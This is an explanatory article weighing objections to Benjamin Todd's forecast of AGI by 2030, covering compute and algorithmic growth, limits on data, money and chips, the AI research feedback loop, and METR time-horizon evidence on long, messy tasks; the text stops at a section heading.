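# Objections to Benjamin Todd's "The case for AGI by 2030" and how much they weigh

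## What does "The case for AGI by 2030" argue?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people can. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd's *The Case for AGI by 2030* argued that such systems had a real chance of arriving within about five years. Todd cofounded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers. He had been writing about AGI since 2014, when he thought it very unlikely to arrive within five years. He described himself as a non-expert and based the article on other people's data.

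The article was the first chapter of a guide for people who might move into work on the risks of AI, many of them new to the subject. In the same year, 80,000 Hours made AGI its main focus, saying it was plausible that the leading companies would build it by 2030. Someone choosing a career only needs AGI by 2030 to be likely enough to plan around, even if it isn't probable. Todd's conclusion has a cautious form and a bolder one.

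Todd used "AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that is at least human-level at most cognitive tasks, which leaves out robots and physical work. He put little weight on the exact threshold. He thought AGI had more or less arrived already under a loose definition (better than almost everyone at an hour's reasoning) and might well take longer than his forecast under a strict one (cheaper and better than a person at almost all remote work). He most wanted to predict AI that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. The revised article of October 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, defines AGI more strictly, as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, so the odds in the two versions are not directly comparable.

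Todd didn't number his steps, but they run like this:

1. Four things have driven recent progress in AI, and behind all four lie more computing power and more research effort.
2. Computing power and research effort can go on growing at about their present pace until at least 2028.
3. If they do, AI's abilities will go on rising at about their recent pace. By 2028 that means better-than-human reasoning, expert knowledge in every field and the ability to finish projects of several weeks unaided.
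4. AI with those abilities could speed up AI research itself, and this would be enough for very large effects on society, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.
5. Computing power and research effort cannot keep growing at this pace much beyond 2030. By around then, either AI has become good enough to sustain its own progress or progress slows.

Conclusion: AGI by about 2030 is a serious possibility, with something like even odds, and a probability below 10% is overconfident.

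Premises 1 to 4 are the reason to think AGI could come soon. Premise 5 is why Todd thought that if it didn't come soon, it might not come for a long time.

### The four drivers

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. The model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in some text and predicts a missing piece. The training software compares the prediction with the original, then adjusts the parameters slightly in a way that should improve the next prediction. This repeats over trillions of pieces of data. More computing power ("compute") makes it possible to use more parameters and data. Todd's evidence that this works is that scores on many different tests have risen fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute. Researchers call this pattern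 a scaling law, though it is only a regularity in the data.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that succeed. Chatbots first became useful through a version in which human raters picked the more helpful answers. Todd focuses on a version that instead uses problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and if the final answer is right, developers adjust the model towards reasoning of that kind. This mostly failed before 2023 because errors piled up along the chain, and a model that never gets near the right answer gives developers no successful attempts to reinforce.

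Using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason started to work in 2024, just as many people were saying that AI had stalled. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the relevant field can mostly answer and others mostly can't, even with half an hour to search Google. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored little better than guessing. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning to a later model, GPT-4o, to make o1, which scored 70%, about level with the PhDs. Its successor, o3, outscored them three months later.

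Todd thought this driver could be scaled up much further, partly because it was still so cheap. The reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched many of o1's results, had probably cost about $1 million, and the richest companies could afford a thousand times that. The method also produces its own training data. A developer can give a model 100,000 maths problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them, so that it can solve harder problems. This depends on having answers that can be checked. For business strategy or writing, where nobody can check the work quickly, Todd expected the method to work to some degree but more slowly, and he considered how well it would work a crucial question.

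Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could work usefully on a problem for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. OpenAI had found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it ran for up to 100 times longer than normal. Todd therefore expected that in 2026 someone with an important enough problem could pay 100,000 times the normal price for an answer that would otherwise be unavailable until 2028. Researchers can also train a new model on the slow, expensive answers so that it gives nearly the same answers at once. They can then let the new model run for longer and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in essentially this way, within days and without learning from human games.

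Agent scaffolding is software that gives a model memory and tools and runs it in a loop, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. The user sets a goal, and the model makes a plan, acts through its tools, stores the results and revises the plan, repeating this until it finishes or fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that typically take a person about an hour each, GPT-4 solved almost none alone and about 20% with simple scaffolding. With o3, the figure reportedly passed 70%.

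Small gains in reliability matter a great deal for agents. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a twenty-step task only 12% of the time, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 82% of the time. An agent can therefore go from useless to useful rather suddenly. Todd still called agency the most uncertain of the four drivers, because there were hardly any good ways to measure it and more fundamental breakthroughs might be necessary.

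Todd also projected that at least one more driver of progress on the scale of reasoning models would emerge within four years, since such drivers had appeared every year or two and both compute and the research workforce were growing. He also saw some chance of an advance as basic as deep learning. The argument relies quite heavily on this extrapolation from a handful of cases, because it is his reason for thinking that overall progress can continue when gains from one method slow.

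### The effective-compute sum

The compute that goes into training the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. Spending accounted for a factor of 2.5, faster chips for 1.3 and a better fit between chips and AI work for another 1.3, which multiply to 4.2. Meanwhile better algorithms were cutting the compute necessary for a given result about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Effective compute is computing power used in training, multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, so the two rates multiply:

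4 × 3 = 12 times a year

12 × 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 248,832, or about 250,000 times in five years

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so five years of growth from then ends in early 2028. One more month at the same rate brings the total to Todd's figure of 300,000 times GPT-4. By his count, that increase is as large as the one from GPT-2, which in 2019 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4, which could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams, so he calls the hypothetical 2028 model "GPT-6". The name refers to size, not to the models OpenAI has since released under that number.

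The comparison with past growth is loose. If effective compute had grown twelvefold a year over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, it would have increased only about 21,000-fold. A 300,000-fold increase requires growth of about 23-fold a year, nearly double the rate Todd projected.

About a thousandfold of the projected gain comes from extra computing power (fourfold a year for five years), and the remaining 243-fold comes from better algorithms (threefold a year). Growth in computing power is much easier to measure than algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research group, put growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, in figures updated in November 2026. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might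 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the standard threefold figure to a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. These estimates suggest that the threefold figure is, if anything, low. But the 16- to 60-fold estimate also includes later stages of training, which overlap with Todd's second driver, so using it in place of the 3 would count some of the same progress twice.

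### From compute to abilities, and from abilities to AI research

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. To get to what comes out, Todd extended recent trends on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If the drivers carry on at their old rates, he reasoned, the scores should too. Some of his projections:

| Benchmark | What it tests | End of 2024 | Projection for end of 2026 |
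|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3,000 questions at the frontier of expert knowledge | 9% | 40% or far higher |
| FrontierMath | Problems that call for professional mathematicians | 25% | 50% or far higher |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering problems | 70% | Close to the maximum |
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research engineering tasks | Better than experts who have two hours | Better than experts who have 10 to 100 hours |

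Todd relied most on a fifth measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Todd used this trend to forecast that by the end of 2028 AI would be able to complete projects lasting several weeks.

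Todd expected much of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, because of regulation, unreliable AI systems and people's reluctance to hand over decisions. Many jobs also consist largely of messy tasks, which have unclear goals, need a lot of context or offer no quick way to check success. He expected AI's early effects to come in a few fields where these obstacles are weaker, especially software, parts of science and AI research.

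AI research matters most to the argument. It happens entirely on computers, AI researchers understand it better than any other field, and nothing stops them from using AI in it. This could create a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Todd's rough threshold was AI tools that make a team more than twice as productive, since that amounts to doubling the research workforce.

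His companion primer for 80,000 Hours, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, explains the mechanism in more detail. If AI models approached human level at research, the computing power available by the end of the decade would let them add the equivalent of 10 to 1,000 times the existing workforce. If doubling research effort then more than doubled algorithmic efficiency, the same chips could run more than twice as many AI researchers, and each round of improvement would be larger than the last. With smaller returns, the boost would fade. 80,000 Hours says the historical record may fit the accelerating case, and that a tenfold speed-up would compress a century of scientific progress into a decade.

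The loop could start without full AGI. A system would only need to be good enough at machine-learning research, even if it were very bad at other tasks, such as running a meeting.

### Why 2030 matters, and the odds

A training run on the scale of "GPT-6" would cost about $10 billion, which companies such as Google and Microsoft can afford. The next steps would cost hundreds of billions and then trillions, and electricity, chips and qualified researchers would become scarce. Todd expected growth in compute to slow between 2028 and 2032, and algorithmic progress to slow with it, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

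To show how much a slowdown would matter, Todd calculated that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 50% a year, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years, compared with two and a half for the original. That figure seems too high. Two factors of 1.5 multiply to 2.25 a year, and at that rate a 500-fold gain, the size of one GPT generation in Todd's scheme, takes a little under eight years. It would take roughly 14 years or more if the two combined grew 50% a year. The slowdown after 2030 would still be severe, but it looks less severe than the article suggested.

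Todd's curve for the yearly chance of reaching AGI rises until about 2027, then falls to perhaps a tenth of its early-2025 level by the mid-2030s. From this he drew two scenarios. In the first, AI capable of transforming society arrives by about 2030 and progress continues or accelerates. In the second, progress slows, and AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks while humans continue to do the long, ill-defined work. Todd put the odds at about 50:50, though his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. Since he defined the first scenario by its effects, the 50% isn't strictly a probability of AGI.

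Todd's more cautious conclusion is that putting the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% is overconfident. This needs much weaker premises, so a reader could doubt each one, put the chance at 15%, and still agree with Todd that the possibility deserves to be taken extremely seriously. He cited expert opinion only to support this cautious conclusion. Forecasters and researchers disagreed widely, but every group had moved its estimates earlier, and AGI by 2030 fell within the range.

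Critics dispute different premises of Todd's argument. Those who expect data, money or chips to run out too early reject premise 2. They can still accept premise 5, because they disagree with Todd about whether the slowdown comes before or after AI can help with research. Other critics doubt that skill at well-defined tasks carries over to real work, which Todd thought was the strongest case against his view. This objection applies to premises 3 and 4, and can hold even if the inputs grow as he projected. Others question the evidence, arguing that benchmarks overstate progress and that company heads who forecast AGI have an interest in optimism. These objections weaken the support for premise 3 and should lower confidence in the odds, but they don't show that AGI is far off.

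## Will data, money or chips run out before AI can speed up its own research?

By late 2026, AI was already speeding up AI research, and neither data nor money had run out. Chips are the tighter limit. Their supply will probably grow much more slowly from about 2029, so a lot depends on how much AI is speeding up research by then.

### Data

Pretraining needs more text as models grow, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much text future models will need. Many large models are now "sparse", meaning that only part of the network works on each piece of text. They get better results from the same compute, but need roughly three to six times as much text for each active parameter. By the post's estimate, a very sparse model trained at the largest scale possible in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens (a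 token is about three-quarters of a word). Two recent models had training sets of 36 and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, which would stretch 40 trillion tokens to 200 trillion. A run in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion, too many for repetition to work well.

In the original article, Todd thought there would be enough text for a "GPT-6"-sized training run by 2028. He also thought the supply of text no longer mattered so much, because models could produce their own training data by solving problems with checkable answers.

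*Slowdown After 2028* questions the second reply, because reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. In one experiment, researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt worked. The models trained to reason did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach by luck, so pretraining would still limit which problems they can solve.

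If there is such a ceiling, it is very high in mathematics, where AI solved hundreds of important open problems in October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. But reinforcement learning has grown from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half. Most of the cheap scaling that Todd pointed to in 2025 has therefore happened, and reinforcement learning can now grow only about as fast as total training compute.

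Scaling up pretraining still seems to improve models. Anthropic's Mythos model scored well above trend on a composite of benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours says the leading explanation is a significantly larger pretraining run. This is only modest evidence, because it comes from one model and the likely cause is unconfirmed. Developers are scaling up pretraining more slowly than before, which Todd attributes to their finding even more effective ways to improve their models.

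A newer version of the data objection is about experience rather than text. AI may be unable to learn many important tasks without years of data from real use, and more chips won't shorten that time. Someone learning to run a sales team, for example, may wait months to find out whether a decision was right. The revised article lists this as one way AGI could be delayed, and cites *The Goodhart Singularity* for the argument and *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* for a response.

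The objection seems plausible for much of the economy but is weaker for AI research, where experiments run on computers and small ones finish quickly. The largest training runs still take months, so researchers learn slowly what works at full scale. Slow data collection could therefore delay AI that can do almost every job, but not stop AI from speeding up its own development.

### Money

When Todd posted the original article on LessWrong, a commenter, apparently Vladimir Nesov, argued that it made "GPT-6" look far too cheap. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times as much raw compute as the last. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model two generations later would take 2 × 10²⁹. In 2028 a developer would probably train it on racks of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chips. Each rack would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and cost about $12 million, including its share of the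 rest of the system. The commenter assumed a four-month run that used 40% of the chips' capacity:

1.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 × 10.4 million seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations per rack

2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10²⁴ ≈ 30,000 racks

30,000 × $12 million = $360 billion

The $360 billion figure is the price of the whole training system, which would keep working for years. Todd put that price at about $60 billion, so the gap is sixfold. His $6 billion figure is the cost of using a system for one run.

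Todd was also pricing a smaller run, of 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The commenter's system costs six times as much and does ten times the work, so the two roughly agree on hardware prices but disagree about how much raw compute the next leap needs. Todd expected better algorithms to make up the difference.

The commenter doubted this because many algorithmic improvements help only with particular abilities or depend on data that runs short at larger scales. Discounting those might leave a gain of 1.5-fold a year instead of Todd's threefold, or about 7.6-fold over five years instead of 243-fold. Todd's thousandfold increase in raw compute would then give only about 7,600 times GPT-4's effective compute, about a fortieth of his 300,000. Closing that gap would take about two more years if compute kept growing fourfold a year and algorithms 1.5-fold. So even if the commenter is right, "GPT-6" would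 arrive in early 2030 instead of early 2028, provided that the money lasts.

Todd replied that some allowance for better algorithms still made sense, but that the technical details were outside his expertise. The commenter had asked which gains persist in the largest training runs. The higher estimates of algorithmic progress published since then don't answer that, because they mostly measure how little compute later models need to match an ability that a leading model already has.

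Training systems may become too expensive to keep growing at the current rate. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of a leading system at $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same rate of growth, the cost would reach $140 billion in 2028, which the post calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably couldn't happen without a huge commercial success. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. Its growth would drop from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years. One reply to the post estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year, because factories would still be expanding, which would shorten the wait to about 17 years.

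All this depends on revenue. In 2025 a commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, argued that AI companies' own revenue projections were too low for AGI to be close. Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027, and OpenAI expected $100–120 billion in 2029, less than half of what Microsoft already earned in a year. Todd answered that revenue would lag well behind AI's abilities, and that OpenAI probably thought investors wouldn't believe higher figures. Another commenter asked whether this meant OpenAI was honest about AGI but lying about its sales. Todd said he didn't especially trust its predictions about either.

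The projections now look far too low. By autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $100 billion a year at current rates. Revenue had grown threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. On those figures, the companies can easily afford a $10 billion training run, so the evidence for the EA Forum objection no longer holds.

The revised article then extends the trend to $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of world output, and suggests that AI earning that much would probably be close to AGI. Todd calls the threshold an order-of-magnitude guess. Reaching it requires a hundredfold increase in revenue. If revenue triples each year, that takes 4.2 years, until late 2030. If revenue grows 5.5-fold each year, it takes 2.7 years, slightly longer than the 2.5 in the article, until mid-2029.

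The arithmetic is correct, but the faster date looks doubtful because running that much AI takes a lot of computing power. If the computing power available for AI keeps growing about threefold a year, it will be only about 19 times larger after 2.7 years, so companies would have to earn five times as much from each unit of it as they do now. On the slower path, they would only have to earn about as much per unit as they do now.

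The extrapolation also isn't independent evidence that AI will keep improving, because customers will spend $10 trillion only if AI can do far more of their work, which is the point in dispute. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating. That is a reason not to assume that 5.5-fold growth will last, though it doesn't show that the trend has ended, since one company can lose market share to a rival while the industry keeps growing.

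### Chips and electricity

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips. In early 2025 its most advanced production lines still made mostly phone chips, and Todd thought it could comfortably make five times as many AI chips by switching lines over. But AI chips now take up around half of its most advanced capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so after one more doubling TSMC can increase AI chip production only as fast as it builds new factories.

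Total computing power grows threefold each year because spending on AI chips roughly doubles and the chips get about 1.6 times more efficient at AI work. If chip prices hold steady, TSMC has to make about twice as many AI chips each year, which would use up the remaining slack in about a year. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, but only by taking a larger share of them.

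New chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced ones come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even at full capacity, ASML might make only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve 30% a year, computing power would grow about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

Electricity is a less strict limit. If AI chip sales hold steady, AI will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would take it to 40% or more. That would require many new power plants, which regulation and shortages of skilled workers would delay. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price to get it sooner. More money would also help with chips. TSMC has invested $150 billion over the past five years,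 and an industry earning trillions could pay for much more, though it would still have to wait for the factories and machines to be built.

Slower growth would matter less than the original article suggested. It gave 14 years for the next big leap, but its own growth rates imply a little under eight. The revised article has shorter delays, which the following calculations support. At Todd's old rate of 12-fold a year, two years bring a 144-fold gain. If only compute slows, to 1.5-fold a year, the same gain takes 3.3 years, within the revised article's range of three to five. If algorithms also slow to 1.5-fold a year, it takes 6.1 years, within the range of five to seven.

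Progress would then continue at about a third of its old pace. This weakens Todd's claim that AGI either arrives by about 2030 or may not arrive for a long time, since a field close to AGI in 2029 could still reach it in the early 2030s. The revised article includes a middle scenario of this kind, with a probability of about 30%.

### The research feedback loop

The limits matter less if AI can partly make up for a shortage of chips and researchers. Estimates of how much it already helps vary widely. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. METR's study of developers, published in February 2026, found a speed-up of only 1.04- to 1.2-fold. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the speed-up.

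Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, use such estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. They define this as AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Their simplest method subtracts one from the speed-up to get the part due to AI, and assumes that this part doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses are a twofold speed-up today, a doubling every five months and a twentyfold speed-up as the threshold for an automated coder. The part due to AI must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

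The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from METR's lowest figure, 1.04-fold, delays the automated coder only until spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months instead of five has almost the same effect. The main evidence for fast doubling is the Anthropic surveys. Their trend is still informative if staff have always exaggerated by the same proportion, but it is too steep if staff have grown more enthusiastic over time. After weighing other evidence, Lifland and colleagues give median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down.

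Faster coding speeds up only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would just double their output, which just about reaches the threshold Todd gave in 2025 for a possible feedback loop. Researchers could gain more by switching to projects that involve more coding, but they would still have to choose good experiments and wait for the results.

There is less evidence on research as a whole. Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI makes AI researchers about 1.7 times as productive. OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that AI progress would start to speed up noticeably once AI made coding about twenty times faster, so on these figures the loop has barely begun. Since 2024, AI's time horizon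 has doubled every four months instead of every seven. The faster doubling followed the use of reinforcement learning, so it isn't good evidence that AI was already speeding up research.

Even doubling the speed of research could matter a great deal if growth in chip supply slows. Suppose compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. Algorithms would then have to improve eightfold a year, instead of threefold, to keep effective compute growing 12-fold. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, algorithms would improve ninefold a year, which is enough. But algorithmic progress also depends on compute.

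Sceptics of the loop focus on this dependence. AI companies already use all the chips they have, and any chip running an AI researcher can't be used for experiments. If a shortage of engineers were holding research back, the companies could hire more. On this view, AI short of AGI might at most double the speed of research. Greenblatt's estimate is still below that limit, so it can't show whether the speed-up will stop there.

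The revised article recommends an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the philosopher Toby Ord for its sceptical arguments. Ord has a related doubt about reinforcement learning. He argues that most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use, whereas training is paid for once. If Ord is right, a large workforce of AI researchers would be expensive to run and would compete with experiments for chips. He also expected slower progress because pretraining had stopped growing. If Mythos did come from a much larger pretraining run, that part of his case is now weaker.

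80,000 Hours calls *The case for multidecade AI timelines* (2025), by the researcher Ege Erdil, probably the most influential case against near-term AGI. In a podcast that year, Erdil gave a median estimate of more than three decades until the economy grows by over 5% a year for a couple of years. He still expects AI to transform society eventually. This measure of growth is also a late sign of AGI, because Todd expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and fast growth could come years after AI starts to speed up its own research.

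## Will skill at well-defined tasks carry over to long, messy work?

Some of the skill carries over, but AI remains much worse at messy work than at tasks with a clear right answer, and nobody has a good measure of whether the gap is narrowing.

The objection Todd rated the strongest is that AI could become superhuman at maths and much of coding while staying poor at long, vague tasks. Reinforcement learning works best when developers can check answers quickly, which they rarely can for such tasks, and examples of this work are scarce in the text that models learn from. These tasks also make up a large part of most professional jobs. Software engineers, for example, spend much of their time working out what to build, coordinating with colleagues and finding their way around huge codebases.

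Suppose coding takes up half of an engineer's job and AI makes coding ten times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 50 hours of other work and 5 of coding, so output rises to only 1.8 times its old level (100 ÷ 55). To raise output to ten times its old level, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the job.

In a June 2025 newsletter on reasons to expect a longer path to AGI, 80,000 Hours gave the example of medicine, where AI could already make an accurate diagnosis but couldn't guide a patient through six months of treatment and respond as the patient's needs changed. It also pointed out that markets and governments weren't behaving as if AGI were close. This is weaker evidence, because it concerns what other people believe.

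If the objection is right, a lack of money could also slow progress. According to the revised article, once AI has automated the checkable work, revenue will stop growing and free models will catch up with the leading ones, so companies will find it harder to pay for further research.

### Time horizons

Todd's main reply is that AI keeps managing longer tasks. His evidence comes from METR, which pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results from all the tasks, showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

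According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgement in autonomous AI, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 55 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks that take them about 20 minutes. By September 2026, the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks of more than 16 hours, which is the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure, but they reached 80% only on tasks of two to three hours.

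Todd extends the 80% figure of three hours at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 56 times as long, so reaching it takes 5.8 doublings. That puts month-long tasks 23 months away, in August 2028. With a doubling every seven months, the rate before 2024, they would arrive in early 2030.

The four-month doubling rate may be too fast for the 80% horizon. That horizon grew from 20 minutes to three hours in 19 months, which is 3.2 doublings, or one every six months. At that rate, month-long tasks would be delayed until about August 2029. But METR hasn't measured every new model, so the three-hour figure may already have been out of date in September. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power, which it now does.

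Equal multiples of task length don't add equal difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a growth rate that includes the easy stretch will overstate later growth. But the 50% horizon had already passed that stretch by early 2025, and it has since grown at least 17-fold.

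The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that error would shift Todd's date by only about five months.

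None of this shows that the tasks are typical of real work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that AI companies train their models on these same skills, and that at one stage only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most. Getting one or two more right could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

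Critics of short timelines doubt that benchmark scores predict performance at other tasks. Psychologists check this for human tests, but AI researchers have done much less of it. Models may also have seen the questions, or close copies, during training. The critics add that many technologies improve quickly and then slow down, as the fall in the cost of reading a genome did. These are good reasons to distrust a forecast that rests on test scores alone. They are less persuasive against METR's trend, which has sped up since 2024, and the critics give no date for a slowdown.

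### Messier tasks and other fields

METR's tasks also differ from a job because the people it times are new to the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimates that someone who knows the project well could in some cases need as little as a tenth of the time. On that estimate, a three-hour task might take an experienced employee 18 minutes, and AI would need another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months, to handle a month of that employee's work.

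METR also found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. Their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code that nobody would want to use can still pass every test.

Todd answers that AI has improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks, though from a lower base. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth there but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

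If the rates are similar, starting from a low base delays AI in a field but doesn't block it permanently. A field where AI's horizon is 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years at four months per doubling, or almost four years at seven. Todd's reply therefore depends much more on the rate of improvement than on how bad AI is at messy work today.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap could grow even if AI improves at the same rate on both. If the length of tasks AI can complete rises from 16 hours to 64 hours for verifiable work and from 16 minutes to 64 minutes for open-ended work, the difference in hours quadruples, but open-ended work is no further behind in years. The gap counts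 against Todd only if AI is improving more slowly on open-ended work.

METR has started to test whether skill at well-defined tasks carries over to long, messy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI is clearly improving at judgement, but ratings in words don't measure how fast.

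### Reliability, planning and checking

Todd also replies that small gains in reliability matter greatly, since raising an agent's success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. By the same calculation, longer tasks require higher reliability. At 99% per step, an agent finishes a 200-step task only 13% of the time, and it needs 99.9% per step to get back to 82%.

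The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of failure, whatever happened before, and that any mistake ruins the task. Agents can sometimes notice and fix mistakes, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer without reasoning first. A model that did reason first stayed fairly steady up to its hundredth turn. Asking models to reconsider can also make them replace right answers with wrong ones.

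METR's results suggest that bad luck at individual steps explains only some failures. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task. Trying again helps only on the tasks with mixed results. The tasks it always fails probably need an ability it lacks.

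The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons supports the same conclusion. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was close to that, at 36%. By September 2026 the figure for the best models was below 19%, so they were failing at short tasks more often than their success at long ones would imply. An employer who wants to hand over a whole job needs AI to manage the easy parts almost every time.

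Another reply is that long tasks break into short ones, which AI can already do. This works when the pieces are obvious. But METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could solve them independently. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of what came before. Nobody can list the pieces at the start, so planning is the hard part. Being able to do the pieces therefore doesn't show that AI can plan, though its longer horizons are some evidence that it is getting better at such tasks.

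Todd also argues that AI could be trained on work that nobody can check quickly. Judging a strategy is easier than inventing one, so AI could grade the answers and developers could train models on those grades. That would require AI with good judgement, which METR found lacking in its test on philosophical arguments. Training on checkable problems may also improve other skills. OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. Wiblin says people outside the companies still know very little about how large these spillovers are.

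### Can AI learn a job?

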